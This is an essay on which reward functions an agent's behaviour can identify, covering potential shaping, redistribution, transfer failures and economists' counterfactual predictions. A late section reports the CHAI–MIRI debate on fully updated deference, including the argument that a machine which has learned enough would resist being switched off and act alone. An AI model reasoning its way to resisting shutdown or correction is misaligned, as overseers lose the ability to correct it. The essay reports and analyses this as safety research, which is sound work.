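When an agent can stop, her behaviour can determine a kind of zero point for her rewards. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change her behaviour, because she collects it whatever she does. But if she can quit, the constant can matter. Someone who loses 1 at every step will quit at once, but if we add 5 to each step, she gains 4 and continues for as long as she can. Skalse and colleagues therefore set the reward to 0 in *terminal* states, where the task is over. A reward of zero is then as good as stopping,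 which need not be the point between pleasure and displeasure.

### Potential shaping

In sequential tasks, a much larger family of changes leaves behaviour unchanged. Engineers found this family useful when trying to make machines learn faster. A machine that gets a reward only when it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers add small bonuses for progress, which is called *shaping*. Badly chosen bonuses distract the machine. If it gets a bonus for each step towards the goal and no penalty for stepping away, it may collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known faults like this to bonuses that do not come from a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state.

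Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀). The change therefore lowers the return of every history that begins in s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). Since the agent has no control over where it begins, a plan that was best before the change is still best after it.

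Potential shaping also leaves a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities unchanged, since the agent's bonus for randomness does not depend on the reward. Shaping changes Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every action in state s. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax formula by exp(−Φ(s)/λ), which cancels.

In the café task, a potential of 5 at the café and 0 at home turns the coffee-lover's rewards into the walker's. Setting out now earns −1 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 5) = 1 on average, and drinking up and going home earns 5 − 5 = 0. Adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with a potential of −c/(1−γ) in every state.

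*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further knowledge of the task, only shaping and multiplication by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In a particular environment, many other changes to the reward leave an optimal agent's behaviour the same.

### An example with two buttons

An agent is in one of two rooms, X and Y, and has two buttons. The left button takes her to the other room and the right button keeps her where she is. Each step she begins in Y pays 1, whichever button she presses, and each step she begins in X pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. Here is what happens to the rewards if we apply shaping with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10:

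| Room and button | Original reward r | Added by shaping | Shaped reward r' |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, left | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| X, right | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Y, left | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Y, right | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |

Under r, an optimal agent in Y stays there and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In X, she presses left and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pressing right first would delay these rewards by a step and reduce their value to 8.1. In Y, pressing right is worth 10 and pressing left is worth 9.1.

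Under r', Y is worth 0 and X is still worth 9. In X, the left button is worth 9 and the right button 8.1, as before. In Y, the right button is worth 0 and the left button −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. Under both reward functions, the better button in each state is worth 0.9 more than the other, so the agent presses left in X and right in Y. For a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1, the margin is also 0.9, so she presses the better button 71 per cent of the time under both r and r'.

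The two functions describe different tastes. With r, the agent likes being in Y, while with r' she enjoys arriving in Y, hates leaving, and gets nothing from being there. Her behaviour would reveal the difference if somebody swapped the buttons. The 9 she gets for arriving equals the value, when she presses left, of getting 1 at every later step.

### Every reward function that explains a soft-optimal policy

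Shaping shows how to get from one explanation to another. To find all of them, we can run the choice rule backwards. For a soft-optimal agent, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

An observer who knows the policy, the environment and λ knows everything on the right-hand side except V, which is how much each state is worth to the agent. If they also knew V, they could calculate the reward.

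Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that the observed policy does not restrict V. If we choose any number v(s) for each state s and substitute v for V in the formula, we get the only reward function for which the policy is soft-optimal and v(s) is the value of each state.

The formula allows at most one such reward for each v. We chose v before we had any rewards, so we still have to show that this reward gives each state the worth that v assigns it. Cao and colleagues consider the state where the true worth under this reward exceeds v by the most, and show that this excess is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the excess cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the true worth cannot fall below v in any state, so the two are equal.

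For the agent with two buttons and λ = 1, log π is −0.34 for the better button and −1.24 for the worse one. Each row of this table starts from a different choice of v and gives the rewards that follow:

| v(X) | v(Y) | X, left | X, right | Y, left | Y, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.41 | 3.41 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −1.24 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 100 | −90.34 | −1.24 | 98.76 | 9.66 |

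The top two rows are r and r'. The rooms are worth more than 9 and 10 here because the agent also gets the bonus for randomness. Under both functions she goes to Y and mostly stays there, so her behaviour doesn't reveal even which room she is better off starting in. Under r it is Y, by 1, but under r' it is X, by 9, because from X she still gets the pleasure of moving.

In the bottom row, she gets a reward of −90 for entering Y and nearly 99 for leaving it. Once in Y, she still chooses to stay 71 per cent of the time, because staying gives her almost 10 a step and she can leave later. These preferences are strange, but they predict her button presses exactly as well as r does.

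The row of zeros describes a *myopic* agent, who gains nothing by looking ahead, so each action's immediate reward alone must explain how often the agent chooses it. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such an agent. This assumption gives a definite answer only because the researcher has set v to a constant. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion to choose one reward as a canonical representative of the compatible rewards. They state that this criterion does not remove the ambiguity.

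Any two reward functions that explain the same policy differ only by potential shaping, as subtracting one row of the table from another shows. If the states have values v₁ under the first and v₂ under the second, shaping the first with Φ = v₁ − v₂ gives the second. Kang states this as an if-and-only-if theorem and credits it to Cao and colleagues and to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

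### Counting what is left free

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The observer sees k probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent. The observer therefore has n(k − 1) numbers from which to work out nk rewards, and n unknowns remain free, which are the values v(s) of the n states.

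The agent with two buttons has four rewards and reveals two probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. In a task with 1,000 states and ten actions in each, there are 10,000 rewards and the observer learns 9,000 numbers. With a hundred actions in each state, there are 100,000 rewards and the observer learns 99,000 numbers. Adding actions makes the free share smaller, but a task with 1,000 states always has 1,000 free numbers.

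One of these only adds a constant to every reward, so the other n − 1 change some rewards relative to others. In the café task, that leaves one free number, which determines how much of the woman's motive is the walk and how much is the coffee.

Different utility functions can produce the same behaviour because Q adds an action's immediate utility to the value of what it leads to. A soft-optimal policy reveals how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of that difference is immediate and how much comes later.

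*Boltzmann rationality* is another model of noisy choice. A Boltzmann-rational agent calculates the value of each action on the assumption that she will act optimally from the next step on, then applies the softmax formula to those values. Unlike a soft-optimal agent, she doesn't allow for her own future mistakes. In Theorem 3.3, Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly the same transformations of the reward leave both policies unchanged.

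The two models can still lead an observer to different conclusions from the same data. With λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker would set out about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a soft-optimal one. An observer who assumes the wrong model will infer the wrong family of reward functions, though the family will be just as large.

### Agents that never choose the worse action

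We can now work out how much less a fully optimal agent reveals. If the agent with two buttons always presses left in X and right in Y, then Y is worth 10 r(Y, right) and X is worth r(X, left) + 9 r(Y, right). The buttons she avoids must be worth less, which means that

r(X, right) < 0.1 r(X, left) + 0.9 r(Y, right)

r(Y, left) < 1.9 r(Y, right) − 0.9 r(X, left)

Both r and r' satisfy these conditions, as do all the other rows of the table. So does a version of r in which pressing left in Y has a reward of minus a million. A soft-optimal agent with that reward function would almost never leave Y, and an observer would soon notice. An optimal agent never leaves Y under either version of r, so the observer would see no difference. The optimal policy gives the observer two inequalities instead of two equations in the four unknown rewards, so all four can vary independently within limits.

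A constant reward turns both inequalities into equalities, so it fits any behaviour if we allow ties. Cao and colleagues mention another simple method, which gives the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, but not in general. If left in X earns 1,000 and right in Y earns 1, the agent would do better to go back and forth between the rooms and collect the 1,000 on every visit to X.

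Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues identifies exactly which reward functions fit an optimal policy in a known environment. Each one comes from choosing any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state. Every optimal action then gets the reward Ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Ψ(s'), which makes it worth Ψ(s), and every other action gets any reward smaller than this formula gives for it. There is one free number for each state, as with the soft-optimal agent, and one for each non-optimal action, which is the amount by which its reward falls short. For the soft-optimal agent, that shortfall is −λ log π(a|s), which the observer can calculate from how often the agent takes the action.

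The theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out the constant reward, because under it she would sometimes press right in X. But an agent can be optimal without alternating between equally good options. Someone who likes two routes equally may take the same one every morning out of habit, and an observer who makes the assumption will wrongly infer that she prefers it.

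Skalse and colleagues also conclude from the same theorem that anyone who wants a reward function only to compute an optimal policy in this environment can use any member of the family.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

In the café task, the reward for setting out has been the same in any weather. A more general reward function, R(s,a,s'), lets the reward also depend on the state s' where the agent ends up. The original walker gets 1 whether she reaches the café (probability 0.8) or rain sends her home (probability 0.2). A second walker might get 1.5 for reaching the café and −1 for being sent home, which averages (0.8 × 1.5) − (0.2 × 1) = 1. A third might get 0 for reaching the café and 5 for being sent home, which also averages 1. All three set out equally often because their decisions depend only on the average reward.

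Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S'-redistribution*. It moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average for each state and action the same. According to their Theorem 3.1, someone who knew the agent's exact Q-function still could not detect it. So even if we could read the worth of every action in the woman's head, we would not know whether she hopes for rain. A policy reveals no more than Q does, because the agent computes it from Q.

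Potential shaping and redistribution are often combined. Shaping with a potential of 5 at the café gives the coffee-lover −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for a walk that ends there and −1 for one that ends at home. These are the rewards of the woman who likes dry walks and dislikes wet ones. Redistribution then turns her rewards into the walker's. When rewards can depend on the next state, a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to these two kinds of change (Theorem 3.3).

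Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that cannot happen. Staying in never takes the woman to the café, so the reward for that transition could be a thousand or minus a thousand. In the two-button task, each combination of room and button has one possible result and one impossible one, so four of the eight rewards are arbitrary for this reason alone.

As long as the transition probabilities stay fixed, an observer can ignore how reward is distributed across next states. Cao and colleagues note that he can replace R(s,a,s') with its average over next states and get a reward function r(s,a) that explains the same behaviour. Because r(s,a) does not depend on the next state, it has no reward to redistribute between next states.

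### Places the agent never goes

An observer sees histories rather than the policy itself, so he learns what the agent does only in the states she visits. Soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents eventually visit every state they can reach from where they start. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.4 that these agents' histories leave the same ambiguity as their policies, except that the rewards in unreachable parts of the environment are also arbitrary. If there were a third room with no way in, we could not learn from the agent's behaviour what she would do there or how much she would like it.

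An optimal agent may avoid places that she could easily reach, and then we can't identify the rewards there from her behaviour alone. Suppose she starts in Y, where each press of the right button gives a reward of 1 and keeps her there. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10. She never moves to X, which might give a reward of 0 or 1,000 a step. If it gives 1,000, being in X is worth 10,000, so the reward for pressing the left button to leave Y must be less than 10 − (0.9 × 10,000) = −8,990.

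In the same way, someone who has never left her village may think the city is dull, or that it is wonderful but the journey is unbearable. Theorem 3.6 gives the general result. The rewards in states that the agent could visit but doesn't are effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for moves leading there may have to offset them so that it still prefers not to go.

In practice this can also happen with agents who are only slightly random. With λ = 0.1, the soft-optimal agent presses left in Y about once in 8,100 steps. An observer who watched her for a few hundred steps would probably never see her leave, and would learn little more about X than he would from a perfectly optimal agent. He could solve this by watching for longer, but that would not help with an optimal agent.

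### Continuous states and actions

These results cover tasks with a finite number of states and actions, but a driver can be anywhere on a road and turn the wheel to any angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the account of soft-optimal agents to very general spaces of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed last step. There are now infinitely many states, so we can no longer count free numbers, but a function of the state, the potential, is still free. It may vary from step to step, because the reward in these tasks may too, but it must be zero once the task is over.

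Their Theorem B.2 states that two reward functions lead to the same distribution of histories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes on sets of states and actions that have probability zero. These sets include states the agent can't reach, and they can also include individual values of a continuous action, such as a steering angle. If we changed the reward only for turning the wheel to exactly 12 degrees, no amount of driving would reveal the change, because the probability that the driver picks exactly that angle is zero.

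Belomestny and colleagues study discounted tasks that never end, with finitely many actions and states that may be continuous. The compatible rewards are those given by the formula of Cao and colleagues, but the values v are now a function on a continuous space.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also provide a test for whether a change to the reward would affect the agent's behaviour. The test is to imagine that the agent's only reward is the change, with no bonus for randomness. If, in each state, every action would then be worth the same, adding the change to any reward function leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

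With the two buttons, the change from r to r' is 9 for left in X, 0 for right in X, −10 for left in Y and −1 for right in Y. If an agent received only these changes as rewards, X would have a value of 0 and Y a value of −10 whatever she did. In X, pressing left gains her 9 but moves her to Y, which has a discounted value of −9. In Y, pressing left loses her 10, while pressing right loses her 1 now and a discounted 9 later. She would therefore have no reason to prefer either button in either room.

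## When the remaining ambiguity matters for a decision

An observer who has learned all that an agent's behaviour can teach him may already know enough for his purpose. Skalse and colleagues give a test for this. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward function R would eventually produce, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to work out from R, such as a policy, a forecast or a choice of present. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all reward functions R1 and R2,

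f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

The function f sorts the reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and g sorts them into groups that lead to the same answer. Skalse and colleagues call each sorting an *invariance partition*. The data determine the answer if every group of f lies entirely within one group of g. The observer can then pick any reward function that fits the data and get the right answer from it.

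In the café task, the coffee-lover and the walker set out equally often, so f puts them in one group. If the observer wants to forecast next week's trips, g does too, but if he wants to know whether to buy the woman a coffee machine or walking boots, g separates them. Ambiguity is *harmless* for a use if all the candidates lead to the same decision, and *consequential* otherwise. The ambiguity between these two women is harmless for forecasting trips on ordinary afternoons but consequential for buying a present, so we can't classify it without naming the use.

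If the data fail the test, a better algorithm won't help, because anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues point out. But data fail whenever two candidate utility functions give different answers, even if one candidate is very improbable or the answers barely differ. An observer whose data fail therefore knows that he could make a mistake, but not how likely or serious it would be.

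### Using the reward where it was learned

People who learn a reward function usually want to compute an optimal policy from it, and most of the ambiguity is harmless for this purpose as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues ranked data sources and uses of a reward function by how much they depend on its details, and optimal behaviour ranks near the bottom. Optimal behaviour therefore reveals little about the reward, but almost any other data source reveals enough to compute an optimal policy. One exception is error-free comparisons between outcomes, which reveal only how the outcomes rank.

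Even strange reward functions produce the right behaviour. One that fits the agent with two buttons gives her about −90 for entering room Y, almost 99 for leaving it and almost 10 for each step she stays. A machine trained to maximise these rewards would stay in Y, because staying for ever is worth 96.6 and leaving is worth 95.7. In X, it would go to Y. The agent would make the same choices if she were fully optimal.

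When the demonstrator is optimal, the harm from the remaining ambiguity depends on how the observer treats ties between actions. If the demonstrator habitually picks one of several equally good actions and the observer mistakes this for a preference, the harm is mild, because the policy the observer computes is still optimal for the demonstrator. But if the observer allows for ties that the demonstrator never reveals, he may infer a reward of zero everywhere, and a machine that maximises that reward may do anything.

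The result also assumes that the machine finds the optimal policy, which many learning algorithms don't guarantee. Suppose the two-button agent is optimal, and the engineer's learned reward function is correct except that it gives minus a million for pressing left in Y. The function still fits her behaviour because she never presses left there. A machine that starts in X and always presses right stays there and earns nothing. One that starts in X and always presses left alternates between the rooms and earns 4.74 in true reward. The second machine scores about minus 4.7 million under the learned function, so an engineer who had to choose between these two imperfect machines would pick the worse one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only the best ones. Potential shaping preserves this full ranking.

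### Swapping the buttons

Suppose somebody rewires the rooms so that the left button keeps the agent where she is and the right button takes her to the other room. The true function r still gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in Y. The engineer has learned r', which fits the old behaviour perfectly, and trains a machine to maximise it in the rewired rooms.

| Room and button | Now leads to | True reward r | Learned reward r' | Shaping recomputed |
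|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, left | X | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| X, right | Y | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Y, left | Y | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Y, right | X | 1 | 0 | −9 |

In X, the machine presses left forever. Under r', it gets 9 at every step, for a total of 90. Its true reward is 0, although it could have got 9 by going to Y and staying there. If it starts in Y, it leaves immediately and gets a true reward of 1, when it could have got 10.

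The potential shaping that turned r into r' added 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s), with a potential of 10 in Y and 0 in X. Before the rewiring, pressing left in X always led to Y, so we could write the resulting 9 as a reward for pressing that button. After the rewiring, the button no longer leads to Y, but r' still gives 9 for pressing it. If we recompute the shaping from the room the machine actually enters, we get the rewards in the last column of the table. A machine that maximises those rewards presses right in X and left in Y, which is also optimal under r. The additions cancel along every possible history, so they don't change which behaviour is best, however the buttons are wired.

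An agent who enjoyed arriving in Y and hated leaving it would therefore behave like one who liked being there, both before and after the swap. Only an agent who enjoyed pressing the left button in X would behave differently from these two, and only after the swap, so the engineer cannot tell from the agent's earlier behaviour whether the 9 is for pressing the button or for arriving in Y. If it is for pressing the button, recomputing the shaping would be a mistake.

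Recomputing does not protect against a change in the discount factor. With a potential of 20 in Y, the agent gets 18 for arriving in Y, −19 for leaving and −1 for each step she stays. These rewards also fit her behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. But suppose the machine uses them with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying in Y for ever is then worth −100, whereas under the true rewards it would be worth 100. Leaving is worth −19, so the machine leaves. It never returns, because the 18 for coming back is less than the discounted 18.81 it would lose by leaving again.

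### A reward for every possible result

Transfer becomes even less reliable if rewards can depend on the action's outcome. The woman who sets out for the café normally arrives with probability 0.8, and her average reward for setting out is 1. Suppose the rainy season reduces the probability to 0.5. One reward function that fits her normal behaviour assigns −65 to reaching the café and 265 to being sent home, since (0.8 × −65) + (0.2 × 265) = 1. In the rainy season, these rewards average 100. Another assigns about 68.3 to arriving and −268.3 to being sent home. It also averages 1 in normal weather, but −100 in the rainy season.

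Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Given any two sets of transition probabilities and any target reward for each state and action, S'-redistribution can turn any true reward function into one that leads to the same behaviour under the first set, but whose average reward under the second equals the target wherever the two sets differ. In the proof, the new rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations for each state and action where the probabilities differ, one setting their average under the first set and one under the second. Two different lists of probabilities cannot be multiples of each other, because each adds up to 1, so the equations always have a solution.

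The theorem applies to any data that can be computed from the agent's Q-function, including her policy and her histories. It is a problem for engineers who learn a reward function in a simulator and use it in the real world, because a simulator's physics is usually slightly wrong in many places. If the transition probabilities in the simulator and the real world differ for enough states and actions, the data place essentially no constraint on the rewards the machine will pursue.

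But the theorem shows only that some disastrous candidate fits the data, and a learning algorithm won't necessarily return it. When the environment changes only slightly, a candidate must also be extreme to be disastrous. If rain reduced the woman's chance of arriving only from 0.8 to 0.79, an average of 100 would require rewards of −1,979 and 7,921. An observer who could rule out rewards beyond ±10 would know that this change moves the average by at most 0.2.

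The theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the next state, so it doesn't apply if we assume a reward function of the form r(s,a). This assumption is convenient, but it implies something about the agent, in this case that she doesn't mind whether she reaches the café or is rained on. It would not have helped the engineer with the two buttons either, because r and r' are both functions of the state and action. When each action has only one possible result, any potential shaping can be written in that form.

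### Predicting choices under new conditions

Economists have studied these failures in detail because they usually estimate utility functions to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has observed. They call such a prediction a *counterfactual*. Data identify a counterfactual if every utility function that fits the data leads to the same prediction. This is the test of Skalse and colleagues, with the prediction as g.

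Suppose the café starts giving each visitor a voucher that we know is worth 2 to her. The coffee-lover's reward at the café rises from 5 to 7 and the walker's from 0 to 2. The trip is now worth 1.8 on average to each woman, and with λ = 1 each sets out 77 per cent of the time, up from 64. Adding the same amounts to two reward functions does not change the difference between them, so if they differed by potential shaping before, they still do. By contrast, the road works that closed the last street changed the transition probabilities, so the shaping no longer cancelled and the two women's behaviour diverged.

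*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the conditions under which an observer can predict behaviour after almost any change. Earlier economists had shown that an observer can predict the response to a known addition to the payoffs, but generally not to a change in the transition probabilities. The paper adds that an observer can predict what happens when an option disappears, with an extra condition if some states disappear with it. An observer can predict what one group of people would do with another group's payoffs, or how people would react to a proportional change in a cost, only under restrictive conditions, which researchers can check against data on the transitions. More predictions are identified for one-off choices, which involve no future states.

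Proportional changes cause trouble because the observer has to know the size of the cost. Suppose a firm pays 20 to enter a market, has a fixed cost of 1 for every further year it stays, and gets 5 for its equipment in the year it leaves. The discount factor is 0.9. Researchers rarely have data on these amounts, so they usually set one of them to zero and estimate the rest from the firm's decisions. Here is what they would get, with the yearly revenue assumed known:

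| | True values | Fixed cost set to 0 | Scrap value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 20 | 29 | 15.5 |
| Yearly fixed cost | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Scrap value | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Enter, then leave a year later | −15.5 | −15.5 | −15.5 |
| The same, with a grant of 12 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| The same, with 60% of the entry cost paid | −3.5 | 1.9 | −6.2 |

All three columns differ by potential shaping, so they explain the firm's past decisions equally well, and they agree about the effect of a fixed grant. They disagree about what would happen if the government paid 60 per cent of the entry cost. With that subsidy, the firm in the middle column could make money by entering and leaving repeatedly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in a numerical model of entry and exit. When they set fixed costs to zero, the model overestimated the effect of a proportional subsidy on turnover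 and welfare. When they set the scrap value to zero, the predictions were also wrong and could go in the wrong direction.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues then examined the problem using data on American farmland. In 2013, Paul Scott had estimated how owners decide whether to plant crops on a field, setting some of the costs of switching between uses to zero because he lacked better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland sale prices, which they treated as a measure of a field's value to its owner, and on that evidence rejected the zeros. The model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with or without the zeros. But it predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. Using land prices requires assumptions about the land market, but the comparison still shows that a restriction can leave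 one prediction unchanged while reversing the direction of another.

Restrictions of this kind are common in economics and machine learning. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that an observer can single out one reward function by fixing a known average of the rewards in each state, for example by setting one action's reward to zero everywhere or making the rewards in each state add up to zero. If we set the right button's reward to zero in both rooms, we get r', the reward function that failed when the buttons were swapped. If we set the left button's reward to zero, or make the rewards in each room add up to zero, we get different numbers, but a machine that maximises them in the rewired rooms still ends up in X for ever. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) warns that setting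 one option's payoff to zero is "not innocuous" for the same reason.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers drivers who demonstrate their skills on a closed test track and a car that must then drive in a city. The paper fixes the average reward in each state before transferring anything, and notes that the transferred reward is defined only under this restriction. It then compares two ways of estimating that reward. Solving for the reward and the new policy together makes the result less sensitive to one source of error than solving for them in turn, but with unlimited data both methods arrive at the same reward function, the one the restriction picked out. If the restriction is false, more accurate estimation will therefore bring the car closer to the wrong policy.

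Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, proposes that researchers state which utility functions their model treats as equivalent, then check whether the quantity they care about is the same for all of them. If it isn't, any definite answer comes from the restriction, not the data. Gao finds that percentage changes in welfare usually fail this check. With λ = 1, the café's voucher raises the value of being at home from 2.06 to 2.94, or 43 per cent. If we first add 1 to every reward, which doesn't change the woman's behaviour, the same voucher raises it from 4.06 to 4.94, or 22 per cent. The gain is 0.88 in both cases. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that welfare is generally harder to predict than behaviour. A change in welfare can be identified only if behaviour can be, and even that is not always enough.

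When several agents affect one another, fewer predictions can be identified. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that even a known addition to payoffs, whose effects can be identified with one agent, can have unidentified effects in a game. This is because each player's rivals are part of her environment, and they change their behaviour when payoffs change.

### Averaging over candidates

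An observer who can't narrow the candidate utility functions to one may still have to make a decision. The standard advice is to weight each candidate by its probability and choose the option with the highest average utility. Suppose the observer of the café thinks the woman is a coffee-lover with probability 0.6 and a walker with probability 0.4. On his scale, the coffee-lover gets 1 from a coffee machine and 0 from walking boots, and the walker gets 0 from the machine and 1 from the boots. The machine has an average utility of 0.6 and the boots 0.4, so he buys the machine.

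Now he doubles the walker's utilities, so the boots are worth 2 to her and the machine is still worth 0. The machine's average is still 0.6, but the boots' average is now 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so he buys the boots. Doubling the utilities changes none of a walker's choices among lotteries, and the observer has learned nothing new about the woman. The unit of utility is arbitrary for any single candidate, but it can change the decision when he averages over candidates. Here, any factor above 1.5 reverses it. Adding a constant to one candidate's utilities doesn't affect the decision, because it changes both presents' averages by the same amount.

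The difficulty is like deciding which of two customers would enjoy the last cup of coffee more, except that here at most one of the two women exists. Assuming a value of λ would fix the scale, but the observer has no evidence that λ would be the same for a coffee-lover and a walker.

He could also stretch each candidate's utilities so that they run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. This treats the candidates alike, but it makes the decision depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the shop also sells decaffeinated coffee, which the coffee-lover would dislike as much as she would like the machine, and which the walker doesn't care about either way. For the coffee-lover, the decaffeinated coffee is now 0, the boots 0.5 and the machine 1. The walker's utilities don't change. The machine still averages 0.6, but the boots now average (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.7, so the observer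 would switch to the boots because of an option he was never going to buy.

Before deciding, he could try to find out more. The *value of information* is the amount by which he expects a discovery to improve his decision. With the original numbers, he expects 0.6 if he buys the machine now and 1 if he first learns which woman she is, so learning this is worth 0.4 to him. Watching her for another thousand ordinary afternoons would be worth nothing, because it can't change the odds. With λ = 0.5, watching her for a single afternoon with the last street closed would be worth 0.28. When ambiguity is harmless, resolving it has no value for the decision at hand.

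These values also depend on the unit of utility. If the walker's utilities are doubled, the expected utility is 0.8 from buying the boots now and (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.4 from learning the answer first, so the information is worth 0.6. An observer who is unsure about the unit cannot say exactly how much effort to spend on learning the answer.

### An assistant with nothing left to learn

The observer could also let the woman choose her own present. If she picks the right one nine times out of ten, letting her choose is worth 0.9, compared with 0.6 for his best guess. Russell's group at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley hopes to use the same reasoning to make AI systems safer. In an *assistance game*, a machine has to maximise a person's utility function without being told what it is, so it has to learn the function from what the person does. A machine that is unsure what people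 want has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine with three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches quickly for the off switch. That is strong evidence against blue, but the machine would still have only an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they actually want. The machine should therefore accept being switched off if it expects them to achieve more than half of what is possible, by its own standards. If a million theories remained instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

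Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that the machine would do better to resist being switched off, go on learning until it knows what people want, and then act on that knowledge. In the café, an observer who could find out the answer for himself would expect 1 from doing so, and only 0.9 from leaving the choice to the woman. Once the machine has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, a problem they call *fully updated deference*. But it will have learned whatever utility function its designers' learning rule leads to, which may not be the one people have. If the rule is faulty, people will most need to correct the machine when it no longer has a reason to let them.

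Unidentified utility functions don't solve this problem, because uncertainty that no observation can reduce has the same effect on decisions as a fixed utility function. A machine can therefore stop deferring without ever becoming certain. An observer who will only ever see ordinary afternoons maximises 0.6 times the coffee-lover's utility plus 0.4 times the walker's, and buys the coffee machine. If the woman protests, he has a reason to listen only if he thinks a walker would be more likely to protest than a coffee-lover. In that case her protest is a new kind of evidence, and once he has taken it into account he again maximises a weighted average, with new weights.

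Russell replied that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons he and his colleagues had originally given. It starts with a weak prior over utility functions and converges gradually as it learns. Once it has converged on the right utility function, it already does what people want, so they have no reason to switch it off. He also thought that having a machine search for human values was far more practical than writing them down, just as it is easier to write a square-root algorithm than to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values would almost certainly be much simpler than the values themselves. But he maintained that this does not help with switching the machine off, because a machine that has learned the wrong values will still prefer to get the information it needs from people and then act alone.

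Russell's reply is convincing for a machine that is still learning and has no better source of information than the people who want to stop it. It works as a permanent safeguard only if the machine converges to the truth. A weak prior helps by not ruling out the right utility function in advance, but if another function is observationally equivalent to the right one, observations won't change the odds the prior set between them. In the café, the observer could resolve the ambiguity by asking the woman which present she would rather have.

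## What comparisons between outcomes reveal

Asking the woman which present she would rather have is a simple example of *preference learning*, which infers a utility function from people's comparisons or ratings of outcomes. Comparisons can include options she never has to choose between on an ordinary afternoon, such as a walk with no coffee at the end and a little longer at home.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the observer again needs a model of how utilities turn into answers. Most researchers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability of preferring A to B is

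P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

This is the softmax formula for two options with λ = 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives it by assuming that a person's liking for each option varies by a random Gumbel amount, as economists do for dynamic discrete choice. The probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent.

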